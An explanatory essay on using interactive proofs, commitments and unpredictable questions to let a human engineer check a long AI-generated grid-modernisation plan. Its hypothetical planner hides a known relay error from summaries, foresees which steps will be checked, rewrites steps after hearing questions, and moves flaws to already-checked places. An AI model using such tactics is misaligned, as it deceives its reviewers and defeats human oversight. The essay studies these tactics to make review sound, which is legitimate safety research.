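# Unpredictable questions and committed plans in human review of AI plans

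## What does an interactive proof have to do with reviewing an AI's plan?

An interactive proof is a procedure in which a party with little computing power tests a claim by questioning a much more powerful party that it does not trust. Two groups of researchers in theoretical computer science arrived at the idea separately in 1985. Since 2018, people working on AI safety have used it as a model for how a person can check an AI system's work when checking it fully would take more time or expertise than the person has.

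Suppose an electricity company asks an AI (the planner) to plan the modernisation of a regional grid. The plan has 10,000 steps, covering which transformers to replace, which lines to switch off on which nights, and which settings to load into the relays that disconnect faulty lines. An engineer (the reviewer) has to approve or reject the plan but has time to check only 100 steps properly. Step 7,312 loads the wrong setting into a relay, so a fault on one line would black out a whole district. The planner may have missed the error, or it may know about the error and leave it out of every summary, for instance because its training rewarded plans that reviewers approved. The reviewer can't tell these cases apart from the outside, so the review must work in both.

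The reviewer gains little from the planner's assurance that the plan is safe, or from its summary of the plan. Specific questions seem more promising, such as what fault current the setting in step 7,312 assumes and where that figure comes from. Intuitively, such questions are hard to bluff through. The theory of interactive proofs turns this intuition into a theorem, under conditions that a plan review may or may not satisfy.

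### Certificates and questions

In an ordinary proof, one party, the prover, writes out a document, and the other, the verifier, checks it without asking any questions. Such a document is a static certificate. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every set of 300. But someone who has found such a group can prove it by listing the names. The verifier then has to look up 44,850 pairs, which is tedious for a person but easy for a computer. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly.

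A list of names can't prove the opposite claim, that no such group exists, and nobody knows another kind of short certificate that could prove it in general. The grid reviewer's problem is milder in one respect, since a person with enough months could go through all 10,000 steps. But a certificate can't convince a verifier who has no time to read it.

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) set out a wider notion of proof. They compared proofs "written down in a book" with proofs "explained in class". Writing a proof in a book is much harder, because the writer has to answer every possible question in advance, while a lecturer answers only the questions that students raise.

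In Goldwasser and colleagues' formal version, the prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier can toss coins and must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. Both see the same claim, and they take turns: the verifier sends challenges (questions whose answers can expose a false claim) and the prover replies, until the verifier accepts or rejects. The procedure is an interactive proof if it is complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover gets the verifier to accept a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a small probability, whatever the prover does. For a claim n symbols long, the verifier must accept with probability at least 1 − 1/n^k if the claim is true and at most 1/n^k if it is false, for any fixed k once n is large enough.

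Soundness covers every strategy the prover could use, including those nobody has thought of, and the probability in it comes only from the verifier's own coin flips. The verifier therefore doesn't need to trust the prover, or even know what machine it is.

The first example that Goldwasser and colleagues gave shows how this is possible. A small version of it uses arithmetic modulo 7, where only the remainder after division by 7 counts. The squares of the numbers 1 to 6 leave the remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so 1, 2 and 4 are squares and 3, 5 and 6 are not. The prover claims that 3 is not a square. The verifier picks a secret number, squares it and tosses a coin. On heads it sends the prover the square, and on tails it sends 3 times the square. The prover must say how the coin fell. Since 3 is not a square, 3 times a square is never a square, so a prover that can recognise squares answers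 correctly every time.

Suppose the prover had instead falsely claimed that 2 is not a square. Then the message is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. It gives no information about the coin, so the prover can only guess, however much computing power it has. It has a one-half chance of being right in each round and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right in all twenty.

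With a modulus of 7 the verifier could simply check the squares itself. With a modulus hundreds of digits long, whose factors the verifier does not have, nobody in 1985 knew an efficient way to do so, yet the verifier can still ask its questions and mark the answers. (This particular claim happens to have a static certificate as well: the prover can send the factors of the modulus, and from those the verifier can work out the rest.)

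László Babai's system, also from 1985, is similar. In the later account by Babai and Moran (1988), King Arthur recognises the wizard Merlin's supernatural intellect but does not trust him, so Arthur tosses coins and Merlin has to respond to them. Babai and Moran thought this had an advantage over very long written proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which ran to over 5,000 pages. They thought a proof that long very likely contained an oversight, and the chance of a serious one was hard to estimate, whereas anyone can calculate the error probability of a random test. They also saw a drawback. Later generations can reread a book, but a record of random questions convinces only people who trust that the coin tosses were random. Similarly, a regulator who reads the transcript of a plan review a year later cannot tell from 100 good answers whether the planner had prepared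 them in advance.

The verifier's questions must be random. If they followed a fixed rule, the prover could work out the whole conversation in advance and write it down as a static certificate, so asking the questions would add nothing. Static certificates work for the problems in NP. Interactive proofs with random questions work for every problem in PSPACE, as Adi Shamir showed in 1992. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. It includes all of NP, as well as problems such as showing that no group of 300 mutual friends exists.

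### The planner as prover

In plan review, the planner is the prover and the reviewer is the verifier. The claim is "this plan is safe and does what was asked", and a challenge is a question about some step, such as the one about the fault current. Completeness means the reviewer will usually approve a good plan from an honest planner. Soundness means the reviewer will rarely approve a bad plan, whatever the planner replies. A review needs both, because an engineer who rejects every plan has perfect soundness but prevents the company from ever getting its new grid.

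Irving, Christiano and Amodei brought this comparison into AI safety in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and asked which problems such a judge could supervise. A judge working unaided can supervise problems in P, which a computer can solve quickly, a judge who checks a single AI's answers can supervise problems in NP, and a judge who listens to two AIs argue against each other can supervise problems in PSPACE. For answers too long to show in full, such as a 100-page report, they proposed that the debaters reveal small parts. They described the complexity results as "analogies only" and left it to experiments to determine whether human judges behave well enough for the scheme to work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by the number of bits of the debate the judge must inspect, which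 grows only logarithmically with the problem's size for a very wide class of problems.

However, a plan review usually involves only one AI, and papers from 2026 have begun to address that case directly. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful. In their motivating example, which is close to the grid plan, an AI writes a legal contract that would take a person far too long to read in full. They describe the AI as the prover and the human, loosely, as the verifier. In the mathematics, the verifier is a fast algorithm that consults human judgment as seldom as possible. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also has a single untrusted prover, facing a weaker AI or a human, and uses the verifier's control over the machine on which the prover runs.

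*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) comes closest to the grid reviewer's situation, because a person does the checking. A large language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the dialogue begins, the organizer writes out every requirement that the schedule must meet. The organizer then draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with fixed records. If a speaker named Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel that starts at 10:15, drawing the requirement that rules out this overlap exposes the conflict no matter what the model answers. The organizer rejects the schedule after a single failed check, accepts it after enough passed checks, and also rejects it if the rounds run out first. On paper, the same procedure would work for the grid plan with few changes.

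### Where the comparison is loose

Whether a plan is safe may not have a definite answer, unlike whether 3 is a square modulo 7. It can depend on who is affected, the weather, and what cost is acceptable, so two competent engineers could read all 10,000 steps and still disagree. Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value from their model. Chen and colleagues see this as the main reason the classical theorems do not carry over directly, since the theorems assume a mathematically defined computation and human judgment has no such definition. The reviewer can partly address the problem by replacing the claim that the plan is safe with a list of requirements that do have definite answers, for example that every relay setting agrees with the company's fault study, or that no night's work leaves a hospital on a single line. But the review then tests only the list, so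 it will not reveal a danger that nobody thought to include, and for a real grid this may be the most serious gap.

Reviewers also make mistakes, whereas the verifier of 1985 does not. Zhang and colleagues allow for this with a figure c, the smallest chance that the person carries out a given check correctly. If a check done perfectly would expose a bad plan with probability p, the guaranteed probability with a human reviewer drops to c times p. Mistakes can also cause a good plan to be rejected, because it has to pass every check. With c at 0.99 and faultless answers from the planner, its guaranteed chance of passing 100 checks is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The real chance could be much higher, since many mistakes would still pass a sound step. A sensible engineer would also recheck before rejecting the whole plan, though that takes time meant for other steps.

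It is unclear how large c is for work like this. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used a second language model as the verifier and had no human participants. They cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which judges who each saw one step of an argument varied widely in their judgments, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

The protocol with squares works because the verifier chooses its questions by tossing a coin. An engineer chooses by training, habit and suspicion, and looks at the expensive steps, the steps near the hospital and the step with the odd wording. This may well be better than choosing steps at random. Zhang and colleagues accept that follow-up questions can direct attention to suspicious entries, but they warn that the guarantee for random draws does not automatically cover such questions. Soundness is a probability over the verifier's coin tosses, so it can't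 be calculated for an engineer who tosses none. The reviewer's protection then depends on how badly the planner guesses which steps will be checked. A planner trained on thousands of engineering reviews might guess rather well, and could take great care over the 100 steps this engineer was likely to open while leaving step 7,312 as it stood.

A planner that guesses badly can instead change its plan after hearing the question. In an interactive proof the claim stays the same throughout, and in the protocol of Zhang and colleagues any revision of the schedule starts a new review. An ordinary conversation about a long plan has no such rule. When the reviewer asks about step 7,312, the planner can reply that the setting is a placeholder and that step 7,900 corrects it, even though it wrote step 7,900 only after hearing the question. The reviewer has not read the other 9,900 steps and so cannot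 contradict it. How useful interactive proofs are to this reviewer therefore depends on whether the planner can foresee the questions and whether anyone can hold it to the plan it had before it heard them.

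## Why must the plan be fixed before the questions are known?

The prover must not know the next question when its claim becomes final. This rule guards against both foreseeing a question and editing the plan after hearing it. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022), a textbook manuscript, states that soundness holds only if the prover does not know which challenge will come next each time it sends a response. Two small examples show how much the order of moves matters. In both, the false claim and the verifier's checks stay the same, and only the order changes.

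### A false sum modulo 101

The sum-check protocol is the main tool behind Shamir's result that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE. The prover states the value of a sum with too many terms for the verifier to add up. Each term is the value of a polynomial when every variable is set to 0 or 1, so thirty variables give more than a billion terms. The protocol handles one variable per round, so it needs only thirty rounds.

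One round can be worked by hand using arithmetic modulo 101. In this example, the true polynomial for the round is h(x) = x² + 1, so h(0) = 1, h(1) = 2, and the true sum is 3. An honest prover claims 3 and sends h. The verifier checks that the polynomial it received has degree at most 2 (no power of x higher than x²) and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum. Then it picks a test point from 0 to 100 and compares the polynomial with the true h at that point. In the full protocol, later rounds establish the true value, but this example assumes that the verifier can look up one value of h.

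Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 5. It can't send h, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so it needs another polynomial g. If it knows that the test point will be 7, g only has to satisfy g(0) + g(1) = 5 and g(7) = h(7) = 50. A straight line has two coefficients, which is enough to meet both conditions, and g(x) = 85x + 61 works. Its values at 0 and 1 are 61 and 146, which add up to 207, and 207 leaves the remainder 5. Its value at 7 is 656, which leaves the remainder 50. The verifier finds nothing wrong, however many times it repeats the test at 7.

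If the verifier draws the point only after receiving g, 99 of the 101 possible points will expose the same g, because it agrees with h only at 7 and 78.

No other false polynomial of degree at most 2 does better. The difference g − h can't be zero everywhere, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5 − 3 = 2. Each point r where g and h agree contributes a factor (x − r) to the difference, and a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2 can have at most two such factors. So g and h agree at two points at most, and a false g passes with probability at most 2/101, or just under 2%. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced the technique, in which the verifier asks for the coefficients before it draws its random number.

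For the full protocol, MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give the bound m·d/p, where m is the number of variables, d the highest degree in any one of them and p the prime modulus. With thirty variables and degree 2, a modulus of 101 would give a bound of 60/101, which is useless. A 128-bit prime would make the bound negligible.

The prover can cheat without knowing the exact test point if it knows the short list from which the verifier will choose. Suppose it knows that the verifier will toss a coin to choose between 7 and 20. Then g(x) = 36x² + 65x + 53 has the required sum of 5 and agrees with h at both points, so it passes whichever one the verifier tests.

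The prover can also cheat if it foresees only one of the thirty points. Normally, a false claim about the whole sum leads in each round to a false claim about a shorter sum, until the verifier can check the last one itself. But in the round whose point it foresees, the prover can send a polynomial that gives the false sum and still matches the true polynomial at that point. Every later claim is then true, so the remaining rounds can't reveal the original false claim.

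A plan review is more forgiving in this respect, since a planner that foresees one question has only prepared one answer. It is much less forgiving in another. Sum-check relies heavily on the limit on the degree. Without it, the prover could send a polynomial that takes the value 3 at 0 and equals h everywhere else. The values at 0 and 1 would then add up to 5, and 100 of the 101 test points would show nothing wrong. Similarly, step 7,312 of the grid plan is wrong, but the other 9,999 steps may be fine. Thaler describes low-degree polynomials as a "distance-amplifying" encoding, because a change in one place alters the values almost everywhere. Ordinary engineering prose lacks this property, so the rule about the order of moves carries over to the grid plan, but the 99-in-101 chance of catching a lie does not.

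### Colours in locked boxes

In sum-check, the prover fixes its claim by sending it. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) describes a proof in which the prover fixes its claim without showing it. The prover is given a network of dots, some joined by lines, and claims that it can colour the dots with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour.

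In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours, locks each dot's colour in its own box and hands all the boxes to the verifier. The verifier then picks a line at random. The prover hands over the keys to the boxes for the two dots it connects, and the verifier rejects if their colours match. For a network with m lines, they repeat this m² times, with a new shuffle and new boxes each time.

The smallest network that cannot be validly coloured with three colours has four dots, with six lines joining every dot to the other three. Whatever the prover puts into the boxes, at least one line has the same colour at both ends, so the verifier picks such a line with a probability of at least 1/6 in each round. A cheating prover therefore has at most a (5/6)^36 chance, or about 1 in 700, of passing all 36 rounds.

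If the prover can choose the colours after the verifier has named the line, it can answer "red and blue" every time. Each answer is valid by itself, so the prover passes 36 rounds or 36,000, on any network, even though it has no colouring of the whole network.

Goldreich and colleagues use the same trick in their own proof for a different purpose, to show that the verifier learns nothing about the colouring. They describe how to forge a record of the conversation without knowing a colouring. The forger guesses a line, puts two different colours into the boxes at its ends and rubbish into the rest, and waits to see which line the verifier picks. If the guess was right, the forger keeps the round. Otherwise it deletes the round and tries again. With six lines this takes about six tries per round. When a colouring exists, no efficient test can tell the forged record from a genuine one. The same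 method also produces a record with no wrong answers for the four dots, which have no colouring. A record of good answers is therefore no evidence that a colouring exists to someone who can't tell whether the prover locked the boxes before the verifier chose the line.

A lock of this kind is called a commitment. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture on proofs for language models, defines two properties of commitments. A commitment is binding if the prover cannot open the same box to show different contents, and hiding if the verifier learns nothing about the contents before the box is opened. Only binding protects the verifier, since hiding protects the prover's secret, and a planner has no obvious right to keep secrets from the company that ordered the plan. For the grid, the planner could therefore hand over all 10,000 steps in the open. A copy that the planner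 cannot edit is a sufficient lock, though a hash function can provide a more compact one.

Choosing answers after the questions are known can hide errors in a real plan, much as it does in the colouring. When a fault occurs, the relay nearest to it should disconnect its line first, and the relays further back should wait. Suppose relay B must wait 0.3 seconds longer than relay A, and relay C must wait 0.3 seconds longer than B. The plan sets A to 0.3 seconds and C to 0.6, so no setting for B can be right. A planner that has not fixed its plan can say that B waits 0.6 seconds when asked about A and B, and 0.3 seconds when asked about B and C, and both answers will look correct. A fixed plan contains only one figure for B, so at least one of the two checks must fail. Even if the plan were not fixed, a reviewer who remembered the first answer would notice the contradiction if both questions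 came up, but that will rarely happen with 100 questions about 10,000 steps.

### What a predictable interrogation can prove

Locking the boxes does not help if the prover knows in advance which line the verifier will ask about, because the prover can put red and blue at the ends of that line before locking the boxes. An exact theorem covers the extreme case, in which the prover can foresee every question the verifier will ask.

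An example in *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak's draft textbook (2007), makes the theorem easy to guess. Marla claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi by taste. While her back is turned, Arthur fills two unmarked cups, choosing at random which drink goes on the left, and they do this 50 times. If Marla can't taste the difference, her chance of getting all 50 right is 1 in 2^50. But if Arthur always put the Coke on the left in odd rounds and on the right in even ones, and Marla knew it, she could send him a list of all 50 answers beforehand, and the tasting would add nothing to it.

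The theorem concerns deterministic verifiers. They toss no coins, so the claim and the answers so far determine the next question. Arora and Barak prove that the claims such a verifier can check through conversation are exactly those in NP, the ones with static certificates.

Because the questions follow a fixed rule, the prover can write out the whole conversation in advance, and for a true claim this transcript is the certificate. The verifier checks that each question is the one it would have asked at that point, and that it would have accepted at the end.

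No such page can exist for a false claim. If it did, a dishonest prover could read its answers off the page. The verifier always reacts to the same answers in the same way, so it would accept with certainty, and soundness rules that out. The theorem also holds in the other direction, because any static certificate can serve as a short conversation in which the prover sends it and the verifier checks it.

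Arora and Barak add that interactive proofs are also limited to NP if the verifier tosses coins but must never accept a false claim. The certificate then lists the coin tosses along with the conversation. A reviewer who demands certainty therefore gains nothing from questioning that a document couldn't provide. The extra power of questioning requires accepting a small chance of error. Complexity theorists believe this power is very large because they expect PSPACE to be far bigger than NP, though nobody has proved that the two differ.

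The theorem is about polynomial running time, while the grid reviewer has time for 100 steps. The argument still applies because it only requires that the planner can predict what the engineer will do, even if the engineer follows no strict rule. A planner that foresees all 100 questions can attach the answers to the plan as an appendix. The engineer would then learn the same things from reading the appendix as from asking the questions, and the remaining 9,900 steps would have no influence on the verdict. Gozon and Tian describe something similar in everyday use, where people ask a language model follow-up questions and look for contradictions, but may still have little idea whether its answer was right.

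Predictable questions can still make checking easier, though the theorem doesn't account for this. In the formal version, the conversation saves no effort because, as Thaler notes, turning it into a document adds no work for either side. But a human engineer in conversation can ask what a term means, skip what is already clear, and get the relevant figure without searching through 10,000 steps. A standard list of questions also puts some pressure on the planner, who has to get the steps on hospital supply right if the engineer always compares them with the company's own records. This is useful, but it gives no evidence about step 7,312 if the list leaves out relay settings.

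Random questions can be useful without any conversation. The mathematician Freivalds showed this in 1977 for the multiplication of two large tables of numbers, A and B. To check a claim that a table C is the product, the verifier takes a random column of numbers, multiplies it by B and the result by A, multiplies the same column by C, and compares the two outcomes. If C is wrong anywhere, the outcomes almost certainly differ. For tables with n rows and n columns, this takes about n² operations, fewer than multiplying A and B again or using any other known check without randomness. The verifier doesn't question the person who supplied C, but C has to be final before the verifier draws the column. Lund and colleagues call proofs of this type "publishable", because an author can write one down now and a reader can test it at random years later.

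Complexity theorists widely believe that publishable proofs cover only problems in NP. But this comparison ignores moderate time savings, which are what the engineer reviewing the grid plan wants. If the plan is fixed and each step contains everything needed to check it, the engineer can check 100 randomly chosen steps without involving the planner. The planner is needed only where the plan omits something, such as the reason for a figure.

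### The grid plan with and without a fixed text

The engineer uses the 100 checked steps as a sample to judge the other 9,900. If the planner corrects step 7,312 when asked about it, the plan gets better, but that step no longer helps the engineer judge the rest. If the planner does this for every step the engineer asks about, a plan with a wrong setting in every relay will pass as easily as a perfect one, and most of the wrong settings will still be there when the work starts.

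A planner that can edit its plan between questions may be able to hide a flaw without repairing it. An engineer who has checked step 2,040 is unlikely to open it again, so the planner can move the bad instruction there. The colouring proof prevents this because the verifier draws from all the lines in every round, including those it has already tested. Zhang and colleagues' rule for conference schedules also prevents it, because any revision starts a new review. The planner can still make corrections, but good answers about the old version no longer count towards approval.

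Fixing the plan and keeping the questions unpredictable are therefore useful only together, because only doing both makes the 100 checked steps a fair sample of the rest.

| | The planner can predict the questions | The planner cannot predict the questions |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is not fixed | The planner prepares 100 good answers in advance and rewrites any step it forgot, so the engineer learns nothing about the rest of the plan. | If the engineer happens to ask about step 7,312, the planner changes the setting before it answers, and wrong settings elsewhere stay in place. |
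| The plan is fixed | The planner gets the 100 expected steps right before it hands over the plan, and the wrong setting in step 7,312 stays where no question will reach it. | Any of the 100 questions may fall on step 7,312, and if one does, the engineer finds the wrong setting in a text that the planner can no longer change. |

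## Must the questions be secret, or only unpredictable?

In the colouring proof, the verifier tells the prover which line it has chosen before the prover hands over any keys. In the proof about squares modulo 7, the verifier hides the result of its coin flip until the prover has answered. Both proofs need a random choice that the prover can't predict, but the proof about squares also needs that choice to stay hidden after the verifier has made it.

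Secrecy and unpredictability are easily confused, but they make very different demands on a plan review. If unpredictability is enough, the engineer can wait until the plan is final, draw 100 step numbers and read them out to the planner. If the questions must also be secret, the engineer has to keep the list from an AI that may have access to the company's email, and word each question so that it gives nothing away.

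Complexity theorists call a verifier's random choices private coins if the verifier hides them, and public coins if it reveals them as soon as it makes them. Arora and Barak illustrate public coins with a prover, Merlin, who can magically see the coins that the verifier, Arthur, has already tossed but can't predict the ones he will toss. Public coins are therefore not revealed in advance. The course notes *Lecture 20* (2025) point out that the prover learns the verifier's randomness round by round. In sum-check, for example, the verifier announces every test point, but only after receiving the polynomial that the point will test.

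### A proof that needs a hidden coin

The standard example of a private-coin proof concerns graphs, which are networks like those in the colouring proof. Two networks are isomorphic if renumbering the dots of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two networks are isomorphic by sending the renumbering. Showing that they are not isomorphic is harder, because no single renumbering proves this. When Goldreich and colleagues published their protocol for doing so in 1991, nobody knew a short certificate of non-isomorphism.

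Suppose networks A and B each have six dots and no symmetry. One such network is a triangle with a tail of one dot at one corner and a tail of two dots at another. Because the networks have no symmetry, each of the 720 ways of numbering the dots of either one gives a different network. The prover claims that A and B are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B, renumbers the dots of the chosen network at random and sends the result to the prover, who must say which network it came from.

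If the claim is true, the scrambled network matches only one of the two, so a prover that can compare networks is right every time. If the claim is false, A and B are the same network with different numbers, and each of the 720 numberings is equally likely whichever network the verifier chose. The scrambled network therefore contains no information about the coin, and the prover is right with probability 1/2. In the version by Goldreich and colleagues, the verifier sends m scrambled networks at once, each with its own coin, and a false claim passes with probability at most 1 in 2^m.

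Now suppose the prover can see the coin. It can report what it saw and be right every time, even if A and B are the same network. The question is still unpredictable, because nobody could have predicted the coin before the toss, but correct answers no longer show that A and B differ. Seeing the random renumbering would help the prover just as much, because it could undo the renumbering and see whether the result was A or B.

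The blind tasting of Coke and Pepsi is a human version of this test. *Zero Knowledge, Interactive Proofs* (Peikert and Shantanam, 2010) uses it to prove that the two drinks are different. A pair of recipes could not easily prove this, because two different recipes might produce the same liquid. The tasting fails in the same way if the prover sees the bottle.

In both tests, the right answer is the verifier's random choice, so that choice must stay hidden. An engineer could test the planner's judgment similarly by showing it either an original step or a copy with a deliberately wrong relay setting and asking which it is. A planner that could read the engineer's notes would pass this test without understanding relays.

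Most questions about a plan don't need to be secret once the plan is final. If the engineer asks which setting step 7,312 loads, the answer is already in the plan, and the planner can't change it even if it learns the question before being asked. Secrecy still matters if the engineer questions separated copies of the planner and compares their answers, because a copy that knows what the others were asked can make its answers agree with theirs.

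### Replacing the hidden coin

Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that a verifier with public coins can check every claim that a verifier with private coins can, although the example with two networks suggests otherwise. Any claim that has a private-coin proof with r rounds also has a public-coin proof with at most r + 2 rounds. Goldreich and Leshkowitz (2016), in *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins*, explain that the verifier does not need "clever questions, which hide some secrets", because random questions that hide nothing are enough.

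The idea is to turn the claim into one about the size of a set. Imagine a list of every network that can result from renumbering A or B. If A and B are not isomorphic, the list has 1,440 entries, 720 from each. If they are isomorphic, both produce the same 720. The prover therefore only has to convince the verifier that the list is long. For networks with hundreds of dots, nobody could write the list out, but the verifier can test its length with public coins:

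1. The verifier randomly draws a rule that sorts all possible networks into 4,096 bins, draws one bin as well, and announces both.
2. The prover looks for a network on the list that the rule puts into that bin. It sends this network, along with the renumbering that turns A or B into it.
3. The verifier checks the renumbering and the bin.

A longer list is more likely to have an entry in the chosen bin. Each entry falls there with probability 1/4,096, so with 720 entries the prover can succeed with probability at most 720/4,096, or 17.6%. With 1,440 entries, the same sum gives 35.2%, but this overcounts the cases in which several entries fall into the bin. If the rule places any two networks independently of each other, the correction is at most 6.2 percentage points, so an honest prover succeeds at least 29% of the time. Over 500 repetitions, the verifier can expect at least 145 successes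 if the claim is true and at most 88 if it is false. If it accepts the claim at 115 or more successes, it will be wrong less than 1% of the time, whether the claim is true or false.

The prover knows the rule and the bin before it answers, but this doesn't help it cheat, because A and B determine the list and the prover can't add to it. The draw must come after A and B are final. Otherwise, the prover could search for two copies of the same network whose 720 numberings include one in that bin.

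The length of the list depends on whether the message reveals the hidden coin. In the private-coin version, the coin and the renumbering together have 2 × 720 = 1,440 possible outcomes. If A and B are not isomorphic, each outcome produces a different message, so the message reveals the coin. If they are isomorphic, each message can arise from either heads or tails, so there are only 720 messages. By proving that there are many possible messages, the prover shows that it could have named the coin.

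Goldwasser and Sipser extended this to every private-coin proof. The prover shows that a large share of all possible runs of coin tosses would lead the verifier to accept, rather than that one secret run does. In a proof with several rounds, the two parties do this one message at a time. They group the verifier's possible messages by how many accepting runs could produce each one, and use public coins to pick a message from the group with the most runs in total. The prover can exaggerate the size of the other groups, so the gap between true and false claims shrinks in every round by a factor that grows with the number of coins. Goldreich and Leshkowitz choose the group at random, favouring groups with more runs, which reduces the loss to a constant factor per round.

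### What it costs to do without secrecy

An honest prover usually has to do more work when the coins are public. It has to find a network that a random rule puts into one particular bin, which Arora and Barak consider harder than recognising which network it received, as in the private-coin version. In *On Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity*, Vadhan (2000) showed that a general conversion can't avoid this kind of extra work if it treats the original prover and verifier as black boxes, running them without using any knowledge of how they work.

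Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, extended Vadhan's result to honest provers that must finish in polynomial time, which are closer to a real AI than Merlin with his unlimited power. Their result assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Particular proofs can still have conversions that require little computation from the prover, for instance when the verifier tosses so few coins that the prover can go through every possible outcome. The computation required is therefore a reason to look at each protocol separately, and it may be small for a simple test.

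An honest prover also becomes less reliable in any single round. It always answers correctly with the hidden coin, but with the bins it fails about two times in three because the chosen bin is empty, so the verifier has to judge it by its total successes over many rounds. Arora and Barak mention that a more elaborate version removes this error.

For a human reviewer, the loss of naturalness probably matters most. An engineer can easily ask the planner which of two versions of a step it was shown. Converting this test would require an exact description of every message the engineer might have sent and every acceptable answer, and engineering judgment doesn't come with such a description. The theorem guarantees only that another test exists, which may look nothing like the original. The original may not stay sound when its coins become visible, so an engineer who relies on a hidden choice should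 keep it hidden.

Unpredictability has no such substitute. If the prover can foresee every question when it fixes its claim, the conversation can prove only what a static certificate could, even if the verifier tries to keep the questions secret. For example, locking away a list of 100 steps to check gives no protection if the engineer used the same list last year.

### Questions that are partly predictable

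A planner will often have some idea of what the engineer will ask without knowing exactly. Min-entropy measures this uncertainty. A question has k bits of min-entropy if the best single guess is right with probability 2^(−k), so with 3 bits the best guess is right one time in eight. In a plan review, k must be based on the planner's best guess when it commits to the plan, given everything it knows by then, including the engineer's earlier reviews and the company's checklists. What the planner learns about the questions afterwards doesn't affect k.

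Suppose there are N possible questions and any false claim passes on at most a fraction e of them. Then at most e·N questions are safe for the planner. The engineer asks each of them with probability at most 2^(−k), since otherwise the planner would have a better best guess. Adding these probabilities gives the false-pass bound, an upper limit on the chance that one check passes although the claim is false:

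chance of a false pass ≤ e · N · 2^(−k)

With N = 1,024 and e = 1/64, at most 16 questions are safe for the planner.

| Min-entropy | An example of what the planner knows | False-pass bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | All 1,024 questions are equally likely. | 16/1,024 = 1/64 |
| 8 bits | The question will be one of 256, all equally likely. | 16/256 = 1/16 |
| 6 bits | The question will be one of 64, all equally likely. | 16/64 = 1/4 |
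| 4 bits | The question will be one of 16, all equally likely. | 16/16 = 1, so no guarantee |

Each lost bit of min-entropy doubles the bound. Cryptographers use the same rule for secret keys that are not perfectly random. Dodis and Yu (2012) give it in *Overcoming Weak Expectations* for tasks where an attacker must produce something unpredictable, such as a forged signature. If the attacker succeeds with probability ε against a perfectly random key, it succeeds with probability at most ε·2^d against a key that is d bits short of full min-entropy.

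The sum-check example with modulus 101 shows that the bound can be exact. A false polynomial can agree with the true one at two of the 101 points. When the prover knew that the verifier would toss a coin to choose between 7 and 20, the test point had one bit of min-entropy, so the bound was 2/101 × 101 × 1/2 = 1. The prover found a false polynomial that passed at both points.

In other cases the bound is too pessimistic, because it uses only the probability of the most likely question. Suppose the engineer asks one favourite question with probability 1/16 and otherwise picks evenly among the other 1,023. The min-entropy is 4 bits, so the bound guarantees nothing. But a planner that makes sure the favourite and 15 other questions are safe passes only about 7.6% of the time. Anyone who knows the whole distribution can get the exact worst case by adding the probabilities of the 16 most likely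 questions.

The bound is of little use when most questions miss the flaw, as in the grid plan. If step 7,312 is the only bad step and each question checks one step, 9,999 of the 10,000 questions miss it. Drawing a step evenly from all 10,000 gives about 13.3 bits of min-entropy. An engineer who draws evenly from every step except 7,312 loses about 0.00014 bits and will never find the error. The engineer therefore has to make sure that every step has a real chance of being checked, as well as making the questions hard to guess.

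Where each question exposes most false claims, asking several gives much stronger protection. In the example with 1,024 questions, suppose each question asked has 8 bits of min-entropy even for a planner that knows all the earlier ones. A fixed false claim then survives three questions with probability at most (1/16)³, or 1 in 4,096. With 4 bits, the bound remains 1 however many questions the engineer asks, because they may all come from the 16 that fail to expose the claim. How many bits a human reviewer's questions have is an empirical question.

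### Which tasks survive imperfect randomness

Machines don't always produce perfect random numbers either. *On the (Im)possibility of Cryptography with Imperfect Randomness* (Dodis, Ong and colleagues, 2004) investigates which tasks remain possible if a random source guarantees only a certain amount of min-entropy. Each bit from such a source might be almost equally likely to be 0 or 1, with a small bias that depends on the other bits.

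Tasks that depend on privacy fail even with such slight biases. Dodis and colleagues proved this for hiding commitments, encryption, and secret sharing, which splits a secret so that no single holder can read it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else, also fail, except for claims that a fast randomised algorithm could settle without a prover. Secure two-party computation, in which two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, fails for all but trivial functions. None of these results relies on an unproven assumption.

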